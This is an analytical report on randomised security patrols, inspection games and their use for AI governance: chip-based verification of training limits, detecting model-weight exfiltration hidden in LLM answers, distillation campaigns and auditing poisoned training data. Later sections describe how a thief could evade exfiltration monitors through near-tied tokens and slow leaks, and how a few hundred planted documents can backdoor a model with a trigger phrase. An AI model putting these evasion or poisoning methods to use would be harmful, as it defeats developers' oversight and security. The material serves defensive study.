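Taylor and colleagues call switching an airport's new schedule on and off to compare the results impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) explain in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that it would also distort the results. Attackers who watch for months would see a mixture of the two schedules and might behave differently than they would under either one alone.

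Success also depends on whose losses count. If ARMOR drives an attacker from Los Angeles to another city, Taylor and colleagues count that as a success, because the system is meant to protect one airport. A national government would count it as a success only if the attack did less damage in the other city.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend combining many kinds of test, which they rate by cost and accuracy. They rate the accuracy of game-theoretic analysis as high, and that of mock attacks, expert opinion and counts of foiled attacks as low. These ratings make sense if accuracy means precise, repeatable answers. But a precise calculation can start from a wrong model, so the ranking should be closer to the reverse for judging whether a defence works against real people.

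### Schedules compared on paper

Some of the most striking results come from simulations, which are also the weakest evidence. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols that treated all terminals equally. Averaged over four games, the police scored 1.11 with three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams scheduled uniformly. Jain and colleagues also tested air marshal schedules on a week of real flight data with invented payoffs. For the largest region, with 2,571 flights, the uniform schedule scored 19 per cent below the calculated one.

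These comparisons assume that the attacker has the payoffs in the model and always makes the best choice. Under those assumptions, no schedule can do better than the calculated one, so the simulations show only how large its advantage would be if the model were right.

The comparison with the airport's old schedule is more informative. Before ARMOR, the police kept one checkpoint in the same place all day and never used the same place two days running, much like the dispatcher described earlier. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who looked for patterns in up to 100 days of observations. The police did better with ARMOR's schedule than with a fixed cycle or a random schedule that avoided repeats. The payoffs were again invented, but the old schedule did let an observer rule out the previous day's location.

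ARMOR's schedules were also robust to some changes in the inputs. Quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks left the schedule unchanged with one or three checkpoints and changed it slightly with two. The expected result for dog patrols changed little when the attacker broke ties against the police. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

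Patrol records are better evidence, because they show what officers did. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues counted how often police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift over two weeks. One checkpoint's share of uses rose from about 5 per cent in the first week to 24 per cent in the second, and another's rose from zero to 14 per cent. An attacker who had relied on the first week's pattern would have been badly wrong about the second.

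In Boston, Coast Guard crews used to patrol much more on one day of the week than on others, and sometimes visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. After they began using PROTECT, this weekly pattern disappeared and crews consistently visited the more valuable areas more often, with no increase in boats or staff. This is the clearest field evidence that a calculated schedule can improve coverage without extra resources. Tambe's lecture reports a 350 per cent improvement in the defender's expected payoff, but that percentage depends on the payoff scale.

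A random schedule can look like a mistake to the people who follow it. One Coast Guard user complained that in 60 days PROTECT had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If each of 60 patrols starts at a randomly chosen hour, about two of the 24 hours will go unused on average, so two gaps were to be expected. Deliberately filling them would have made the schedule slightly more predictable.

### Experts and mock attackers

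The people who used ARMOR liked it. The airport's police director said it "makes travelers safer", and an assistant chief told a congressional hearing that it was one reason the airport had become safer. Israeli transport security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could override its schedules but, according to Taylor and colleagues, chose not to.

Experts can spot an obvious flaw, and officers may refuse to use a system they don't trust, but neither group could see how many attackers had changed their plans. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and decided it met their requirements, but did not disclose the details. Tambe says that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months.

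Byrd, Maya and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects*, tried to make such opinions more systematic, with PROTECT as their main case. Their questionnaire asks users whether a tool is in use, how much it improves on the old way of working and how confident they are in that estimate. A tool that is in use and doubles performance gets a score of 100. The scores make projects easier to compare, but a sliding scale doesn't help users estimate deterrence if they can't observe it.

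Mock attackers come closer to the opponent the theory assumes. The Coast Guard set up a team to think like people with ties to al-Qaeda, using what was known of their aims, skills and resources. The team assessed Boston's patrols before and after PROTECT and found that their deterrent effect had increased. However, the team also gave the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't all be credited to the schedule. The finding is also the team's judgement, not a count of failed attacks.

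Realistic mock attacks are hard to stage. Some officers have to know about them in advance so that nobody gets shot, which makes the test less realistic. A single attempt also provides little evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed.

Laboratory experiments allow many more attempted attacks. In one, volunteers played pirates seeking treasure in a game modelled on the airport's terminals, and earned more if they did better. Some knew exactly how likely each target was to be guarded, while others had no information about the odds. ARMOR's strategy beat uniform randomisation in every condition. Strategies designed to exploit common human mistakes did better still against some players, as the theory of imperfect attackers predicts. But volunteers playing for small payments may not choose targets the way terrorists do.

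A proper test of the minimax guarantee would need capable attackers who watch the defence and strike many times, and a record of the damage from each attack. A single attack would provide almost no evidence, because the guarantee limits only the average loss.

### More arrests, or more crime?

Arrest records provide field data, but they are easy to misread. Jain and colleagues compared the violations found at Los Angeles airport checkpoints before ARMOR, from April 2006 to July 2007, with those found in 2008. The number of drug offences found rose from four to 30, an almost tenfold increase in the monthly rate.

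The police also ran more checkpoints after ARMOR was introduced. According to Taylor and colleagues, they went from only one on any given day to several, because their budget had grown. Police will usually find more drugs with more checkpoints, however they choose the locations. Jain and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the figures.

Even with a constant number of checkpoints, arrest numbers would be hard to interpret, because they depend on both the number of offenders and the chance of catching each one. If 100 smugglers pass the checkpoints each year and the police catch 5 per cent, they make five arrests. If better patrols double the chance of being caught and scare off half the smugglers, the police still make five arrests. If the patrols don't improve but smuggling doubles, they make ten.

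In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found 29 guns in seven stops. A single stop accounted for 22 of them, so the total is a poor measure of how often the checkpoints work. Taylor and colleagues wrote that potential attackers appeared to be "caught at a high rate", but nobody knows how many weapons got through. Three of the seven stops led to no arrest, and someone with a gun in the car is not necessarily planning an attack.

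Taylor and colleagues suggest it would be better to compare arrests at checkpoints with arrests from the airport's other security measures. If checkpoint arrests rise while the others stay level or fall, the checkpoints have probably improved, since a general rise in crime should affect both. The police considered those statistics too sensitive to share.

Boston's figures have the same weakness. The Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards. The increase may reflect better patrols, but crews who know they are testing a new system may also watch more closely or report more of what they see.

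### Trains and snares

The strongest comparisons come from offences that happen every day, such as fare evasion. The Los Angeles metro had no barriers to stop passengers without tickets, and Tambe and colleagues cite an estimate that evasion cost it $5.6 million a year. The metro carried about 300,000 passengers a day, so inspectors could collect useful data in weeks.

Tambe describes a field trial that compared a game-theoretic schedule with a baseline schedule supplemented by expert judgement. The trial covered 21 days of patrols and counted captures, warnings and violations per half hour. Conditions were identical for both schedules, which avoids the main problem with ARMOR's arrest figures. Tambe presents the trial as evidence that game theory did better. In another exercise on the trains, TRUSTS also outperformed human experts at scheduling 90 officers.

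But catching more people doesn't show that the patrols deterred anyone. Three weeks may be too short for passengers to learn the new odds of inspection and start buying tickets. If the schedule did deter them, inspectors would eventually catch fewer people, and the patrols would look worse by the same measure. A fare dodger is also a much weaker opponent than a terrorist group that spends months studying its target.

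The anti-poaching system PAWS uses past patrol records and features such as animal density and distance to roads to predict where rangers will find snares. In an early pilot, rangers searched two areas of nine square kilometres that they had seldom patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. The pilot showed that the model could identify a neglected area worth searching, but it had no comparison group.

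In later trials over six months in two Ugandan parks and a Cambodian wildlife sanctuary, rangers searched areas that the model had rated as higher or lower risk. The researchers compared snares found per square kilometre patrolled, so longer patrols alone could not explain a difference. Rangers generally found more snares per square kilometre in the higher-risk areas.

Srepok, the Cambodian sanctuary, then used PAWS more widely. Rangers there found 521 snares a month in 2019, up from 101 in 2018. This rise is weaker evidence than the earlier trial because a monthly total also rises if rangers patrol more or poachers set more snares. Removing snares protects animals in either case, but we can't tell from the total whether poaching fell.

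These trials mainly tested prediction. PAWS works because poachers have habits, and Tambe describes them as "not fully strategic". A minimax defender instead prepares for an opponent who will abandon a habit as soon as the defender exploits it. Success against poachers therefore supports using data against predictable attackers, but it provides little evidence about the best a defender can do against unpredictable ones.

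### The savings claim

Supporters have credited these systems with saving the US government more than $100 million. CREATE, which helped fund ARMOR, estimated the benefits and costs of three of them, and von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) summarised the results in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*.

| System | Cost, $ million | Median net benefit, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 1.1 | 29.0 |
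| PROTECT | 0.7 | 35.5 |
| IRIS | 1.8 | 529.8 |

The three net benefits total about $594 million, but ARMOR and PROTECT together account for only $64 million. On these figures, the total exceeds $100 million only if IRIS is included.

Maya shows how CREATE arrived at the figure for ARMOR. The calculation assumes that two patrol teams could now provide the security that used to require four. Two fewer teams save about $2.7 million a year at regular pay and $4.0 million at overtime rates. If a quarter of the work is overtime, the average saving is

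0.75 × 2.7 + 0.25 × 4.0 = about $3.0 million a year.

Extra drug and weapon seizures add $145,000. The total over ten years is $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after subtracting the system's cost. CREATE then varied the uncertain inputs, which gave the median of $29.0 million in the table.

Almost all of this benefit comes from the assumption that staffing needs fell by half. Teams and checkpoints are different units, but Taylor and colleagues describe an airport that spent more on security after ARMOR arrived. The saving may therefore be extra spending the police avoided in reaching the same level of security, rather than a cut in their budget. The airport police also work for the city of Los Angeles, so any saving on their wages did not go to the US government.

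CREATE classed PROTECT's benefit as increased security at the same cost, rather than a cash saving, and put a dollar value on the reduction in vulnerability. The estimate covers six past years and four future ones, although Tambe gives 2017 as the year PROTECT ended. If the benefits were spread evenly over the ten years, leaving out the last four would reduce the figure to about $21 million.

The much larger figure for IRIS concerns the air marshal service, whose effect on terrorists is unknown. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had no information on how effectively air marshals deter attacks, even though officials described deterrence as the marshals' main contribution.

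Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) show in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* that analysts can sometimes value an improvement in security without knowing how much security there was to begin with, if they assume that the agency spends rationally. For example, if an agency spends $100 million a year on patrols, one could assume that the patrols are worth at least that much. A schedule that makes them 10 per cent more effective would then be worth at least $10 million a year. But if the patrols neither deter nor stop anyone, the assumption is wrong and the improvement is worth nothing.

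## How much random checking is enough, from arms control to AI data centres?

Fare inspectors on the Los Angeles metro could check only a small share of passengers. Inspectors who enforce an arms treaty have the same problem, but a missed violation can do far more harm. Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied how to use a limited number of checks. Researchers now want to apply similar methods to AI data centres, both to enforce limits on training and to keep thieves from copying AI models.

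### Dresher's inspector

In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited number of checks faces an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. Melvin Dresher of RAND analysed an early version for arms control in 1962. In his model, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes it, the inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and can cheat in one period of its choice.

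Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gets 1 for cheating undetected, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it obeys. If the inspector tosses a fair coin to choose the period, the inspectee can wait to see whether the inspection comes in the first period. Half the time it does, and cheating in the second is then safe. Otherwise the inspection is still to come, so the inspectee obeys. It gains 1/2 on average.

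The inspector should instead inspect in the first period only one third of the time. Cheating at once then earns the inspectee 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and waiting also earns 1/3, which is the value of the game. If the inspectee couldn't see whether an inspection had taken place, the inspector could hold the average gain to zero by choosing the period with a fair coin. A visible inspection reveals part of the inspector's random choice, much as seeing one guard did in the earlier examples.

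With m inspections in n periods, the value is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With three inspections in ten periods, the inspectee can expect to gain 0.48. With six, it can expect only 0.10.

The field soon outgrew arms control. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey applications that include auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

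### When checks deter

It is better for an inspector to deter cheating than to catch it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the inspectee to obey.

Let G be what the inspectee gains from undetected cheating and F what it loses if the inspector catches it, both compared with obeying. If the inspector catches a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average. The inspectee has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which requires

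p ≥ G / (F + G).

For a gain of 100, the condition gives the following figures.

| Penalty if caught | Lowest probability of detection that deters |
|---|---|
| 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% |

A taxpayer who faces a heavy fine may obey even if audits are rare. But a government that expects only mild sanctions, or believes a secret weapon would decide a war, is near the bottom of the table, where inspectors would have to check almost everything to deter it.

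If a check finds a violation only 80 per cent of the time, the probability of detection, p, can't exceed 0.8 even if the inspector checks everything. The penalty F then has to be at least a quarter of the gain G to deter cheating. Late detection is worse if the cheat keeps the gain after being caught. Cheating is then worth G − pF, and no amount of checking deters it unless F is at least G.

Inspectors also have to keep checking when nobody seems to be cheating. Suppose an inspector loses 1 by making a check, which prevents any damage, and loses 100 if cheating goes undetected. An inspector that decides afresh each day will stop checking an inspectee it trusts, and the inspectee will then start to cheat. In equilibrium the inspectee cheats 1 per cent of the time, just often enough to justify a check. Raising the penalty then leads to fewer checks but no less cheating. If the inspector instead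 commits to checking with a probability slightly above G/(F + G), the cheating stops. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections in advance can provide this commitment.

The deterrence condition is weaker than a minimax guarantee in that it depends on G and F, so the inspector has to estimate what the other side wants and fears.

### How many items to check

Suppose r of N items are fakes and the inspector checks n items at random. Each fake escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)ʳ. The exact figure is C(N − r, n) / C(N, n). To keep the chance of missing every fake down to β, the inspector needs about

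n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

checks. For 1,000 items and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, β is 0.05.

| Fakes among 1,000 items | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | about 259 |
| 100 | about 30 |

Random checks are therefore much better at catching bulk cheating than at catching a single small act. An inspector who checks 259 of the 1,000 items will nearly always find at least one of ten fakes, but will miss a lone fake 74 per cent of the time.

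The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of fakes, not the size of the stockpile. If 1 per cent of a million items are fakes, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, only slightly more than for 1,000 items. Finding a single fake among a million with the same probability would take 950,000 checks.

An inspector who only wants to deter may need fewer checks. If the penalty equals the gain, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. That takes about 67 checks against a cheat who needs ten fakes, but 500 against one who needs a single fake. In every case the inspectee must not learn in advance which items the inspector will check, or it will put the fakes elsewhere.

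### Plutonium in a thousand containers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from declared sites to weapons. It plans its samples based on the amount of material a bomb requires, using a figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium.

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty ten of them, so inspectors need about 259 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If each container held 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 950 for the same chance of finding it.

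The state could also take 8 grams from every container. Every container sampled would then be short, but by only 1 per cent, too little for a quick measurement to detect. Inspectors therefore combine many quick measurements, which detect empty or dummy containers, with a few precise ones, which detect small shortages.

Seals and cameras make it harder to remove material between visits. The IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

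Sampling declared material does not reveal a secret site. Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In security-game terms, the programme was outside the attack set.

### Sampling chips and training records

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than software. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to use these chips to enforce limits on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a large untracked supply. The plan would not affect ordinary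 consumer devices, and it would keep the developer's data and models confidential.

A rough calculation shows why sampling suits this task. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and a forbidden training run uses 10,000 of them for 100 days. The run takes up a million of the country's 365 million chip-days in a year, or about 0.27 per cent. If inspectors check about 1,100 snapshots a year, each from a randomly chosen chip on a randomly chosen day, they have a 95 per cent chance of sampling the run at least once. Using half as many chips for twice as long doesn't help the cheat, because the number of chip-days stays the same.

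A state that finishes training before inspectors notice will keep the model, so the speed of detection matters. At 1,100 snapshots a year, inspectors check about three a day. If each snapshot has a 1 per cent chance of catching a run in progress, they would first catch it after about 33 days on average. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run from one snapshot and its records. Shavit describes proving what happened in a training run as a technical problem that still needs work.

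Later proposals focus more on chips that might be missing from the inspectors' list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them. Cameras or secure devices on the chips would then show whether any had been moved.

If a state secretly moved 5,000 of a million AI chips out of its declared data centres, inspectors who checked about 600 serial numbers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Chips break and get replaced, so one missing chip would be a reason to investigate further, but not enough to accuse the state of cheating.

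*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of a group of 5,000 chips that could join others in a distributed training run. Spreading a run over many sites helps a cheat if the sites are small enough to be exempt from the rules or to escape notice, but random snapshots can still catch a run spread over declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore adds ways to find hidden clusters, such as records from companies that supply data centres, infrared satellite images and checks for hidden rooms. None of these methods takes a random sample from a known list, so inspectors can't use the sampling formula to calculate how likely these methods are to succeed.

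Inspectors also need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses, such as running an existing chatbot. The draft treaty suggests restricting how fast chips can exchange data, because large-scale training needs much more communication between them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that would require inspectors to verify all computing above the threshold at which a violation becomes possible. The paper covers specialised AI chips but leaves consumer graphics chips for later research, and it assesses only technical feasibility, not whether a state would admit the inspectors.

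The deterrence condition is hard to meet in this setting. A state that valued a secret model at 100 and the loss from sanctions at 5 would obey only if the chance of detection in time was above 95 per cent.

### Stealing a model through its own answers

A company that sells access to a language model has to keep the weights on servers that send out huge amounts of text. An attacker who controls such a server could hide the weights in the model's answers by choosing between plausible words in a pattern that an outside accomplice can decode. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) treat this theft as a security game in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and propose a defence that uses random checks.

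The defence works because a language model's randomness is reproducible. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates probabilities for the next token, then picks one using a random number that software generates from a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. In the proposed system, a trusted second server repeats it for a random sample of logged answers and flags tokens that don't fit. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

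Honest servers don't match perfectly because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain about 2 per cent of the time. The thief can hide data in these uncertain tokens.

To measure how much, Rinberg and colleagues give the thief a random string of n bits to smuggle out in an answer of ℓ tokens. If the checker accepts at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers, where τ is the number of bits it allows per token, the thief can use them to distinguish at most that many messages. The chance of success without a flag is then at most

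(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

better than a blind guess. Each bit beyond ℓτ halves this figure. Like a minimax ceiling, the bound covers every way of hiding data in the answers, so the defender doesn't have to predict which one the thief will use.

In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic could carry stolen data without detection. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the model might have lost much of its value.

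The company does not need to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data that the checker can recognise, a random sample of 460 will include at least one of them with 99 per cent probability. A sample of 12,460 will include at least 100 with the same probability.

Stealing a whole model means cheating in bulk, which random checks are good at catching. A terabyte of text a day is about 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. A thief who filled 1 per cent of them with stolen data would need 100 days to steal a terabyte. A thief who used only one message in a million would need about 2,700 years, but would be much harder to catch, because a random sample would need about 4.6 million messages to have a 99 per cent chance of including one with stolen data.

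Random checks slow down only a thief who wants to stay hidden. A thief who doesn't mind being detected can send the weights at full speed, and the checks will reveal the theft only after some of the data has left. If the company shuts the server down within an hour, the thief in the example gets about 4 per cent of the model. The company could instead hold back each answer until it passes a check, but then it would have to check every answer.

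The bound also needs several assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, and the logs are complete and safe from tampering.
- The thief can't predict which answers the company will check.
- The thief can't influence the seeds, since choosing among them would be another way to send a message.
- The weights can't leave by any other route, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen disk.

The paper's threat model allows outside attackers to choose the seeds in their queries, but a later assumption rules this out. A company that uses the method would have to stop letting its customers choose seeds.

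### One alarm in 250 answers

A check on millions of answers must also avoid false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the main text. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger an alarm 99 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower. Even that 5 per cent would produce more false alarms than a security team could investigate.

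They left open how a company should combine the evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. In simulated sequences of 250 answers from four models, the rule never detected a thief who didn't know the seed, but it raised an alarm in every honest sequence.

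Their own method accumulates evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 10 per cent and λ is 2. A mismatch then multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If theft raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 40 per cent, the score will typically reach 200 after about 19 answers.

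The real method runs seven such scores for different kinds of mismatch and averages them. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, even allowing for errors in the estimates of q, as long as the prompts and equipment stay like those used to calibrate it. In the tests it raised no false alarms and always caught the thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

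A thief who knows the seed can do better by changing a token only when two candidates are almost tied, because honest servers also disagree in those cases. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that gave the 200-fold slowdown, it never caught one within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years of the traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example. At a company with ten times the traffic, it would take a tenth as long. But a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about nine answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such slow leaks can still carry small secrets.

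### How well the leading companies guard their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by which attackers a company can probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them as follows.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
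| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in most of their highest-priority operations |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

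Anthropic's risk report from August is better evidence, because the company knows its systems and has little reason to understate its security. Anthropic described its protection for its more capable models as inadequate. Sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, as were state attackers using previously undiscovered flaws. The company said no other leading developer met that standard either.

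Rinberg and colleagues hope their method will help companies move from level 3 to level 4. It limits theft through the model's answers but doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk or bribing an engineer, and a capable state would choose the easiest route. The method is therefore most useful as one layer of defence, after the company has closed the other routes. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, lists some of the steps needed to close them. Companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research.

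### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

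The companies allegedly spread their requests across official interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and switched automatically when a provider blocked one route. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. We can't tell from the number of tokens alone how much of a model's ability came from them.

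Rinberg and colleagues' checks would not detect any of this, because every answer is what the model should have produced. The provider has to look for suspicious accounts instead. If a campaign uses 1,000 of a provider's million accounts, a random audit of about 3,000 accounts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But closing that account leaves 999 others, so the audit is useful mainly if it helps the provider trace them.

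Copiers are hard to deter because accounts are cheap. Suppose an account costs $200 and can produce data worth $1,000. The copier gains $800 if it escapes detection and loses $200 if the provider closes the account before it produces anything. The deterrence condition then requires the provider to catch at least 80 per cent of such accounts in time.

The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which reduces the gain from copying. If the altered data were worth only $300, the copier would gain $100, and catching a third of the accounts would be enough. But the agencies also report that copiers test answer quality to detect such changes. A provider that suspects the wrong account will also give a legitimate customer worse answers.

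They also want providers to share information. Suppose a provider investigates only after 10 suspicious samples, and a campaign would produce 15 if it used a single provider. If the campaign is spread evenly over five providers, each receives about three suspicious samples and none investigates.

### Terrorists or states?

Terrorist-proof security is arguably more important than state-proof security. A powerful state may soon be able to build a comparable model itself, and it has a great deal to lose if it uses a stolen one for mass killing. A terrorist group probably can't build such a model and may not fear punishment. Its F in the deterrence condition is close to zero, so the defender has to keep the weights out of its reach. Stopping terrorists is also more realistic than stopping states, since a company at level 3 can probably stop crime syndicates, and most terrorist groups are unlikely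 to be better hackers.

The argument supports reaching level 3 first but gives little reason to stop there. A state could use a stolen model for its own cyberattacks or fail to guard its copy against other thieves. Capabilities can also spread without a second theft. If a Chinese company distils dangerous capabilities from a closely guarded American model and releases the result as an open-weight model, anyone can download it, including terrorists. The House committee describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy.

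## Can these methods strengthen the testing and safeguards of AI models?

A company that builds an AI model can't read all the text it trains on, test every question users might ask, or run its most reliable model for every task. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating all three problems as Stackelberg security games. The defender, a developer or an outside auditor, commits to a randomised plan for its checks. The attacker learns something about the plan and attacks where the checks are sparsest. The paper's co-authors include Milind Tambe, whose group built the patrol systems for Los Angeles airport and the Coast Guard. It sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

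### Planted training data

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They then adjust it using feedback from annotators, who judge which of two answers is better. An attacker can plant material at either stage. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

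Attackers can plant a backdoor with very little training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In their experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after the trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Attackers can also corrupt the feedback used in training, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of annotators' judgements shifted a model's answers.

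Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model in the study was small by today's standards, and a model is easily taught to produce gibberish. But Souly and colleagues also planted examples in the later stage of training to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

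The usual defence is a filter that removes suspicious text. Kim and colleagues argue that attackers can learn to write text that a fixed filter lets through, so they want developers to add randomised audits. The order of moves helps the developer, because the attacker has to plant the data before the developer draws a sample to inspect, and so cannot react to the draw.

Random audits of web text would have to be enormous, though. Suppose 250 of the 260 million documents in a model's training text are planted. By the sampling formula from the previous section, auditors would need to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one planted document. To reduce the number of planted documents to 100, they would have to read about 60 per cent of the text. The audit is worthwhile mainly if finding one planted document reveals the trigger phrase, because a computer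 can then search the rest of the text for it.

Feedback is easier to audit. If 1 per cent of 100,000 judgements are corrupt, checking about 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, although a corrupt judgement may look like an honest difference of opinion. Annotators also have something to lose, whereas someone who plants web pages anonymously has almost nothing to lose. If an annotator would receive $500 for corrupting judgements without getting caught, but would lose $2,000 in future work if caught, the deterrence condition from the previous section requires a 20 per cent chance of detection.

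Audits also differ from patrols in that their cost grows with the number of people to be checked. A guard at an airport terminal protects it against every attacker who comes there, but checking one annotator's work doesn't show whether the next annotator is honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that inspection costs in security games don't grow with the number of attackers.

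To calculate the best audit odds, the developer also needs to know how much harm each corrupt example would do. Kim and colleagues admit that this is hard to estimate, especially when annotators collude or the data keeps changing. They also say that planning audits is an open problem when attackers can observe only part of the auditing policy.

### Assigning the reviewers

Before releasing a model, a developer has people or other AI models look for dangerous faults. Kim and colleagues would treat each area of use as a target and the reviewers as guards. Coding might produce many minor errors, for example, and medicine fewer but much more harmful ones.

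Suppose an undetected fault would cause a harm of 2 in coding, 8 in medicine and 4 in law, and there are enough reviewers to cover one and a half of these domains fully. A domain's coverage, c, is the chance that reviewers find and fix the fault an attacker would exploit there. The formula used for guards, c = 1 − x/u, also gives the best division of the reviewers' effort, where u is the harm in that domain and x is the worst expected harm that remains in any domain.

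| Domain | Harm | Even coverage | Expected harm | Minimax coverage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 50% | 1 | 14% | 1.71 |
| Medicine | 8 | 50% | 4 | 79% | 1.71 |
| Law | 4 | 50% | 2 | 57% | 1.71 |

Minimax coverage lowers the worst case from 4 to 1.71 with the same reviewers. The reviewers can split their time between domains, so the developer doesn't need to choose a domain at random. But within each domain, they should test randomly chosen cases. If an attacker knew which legal questions the reviewers always test, it would look for faults in the others.

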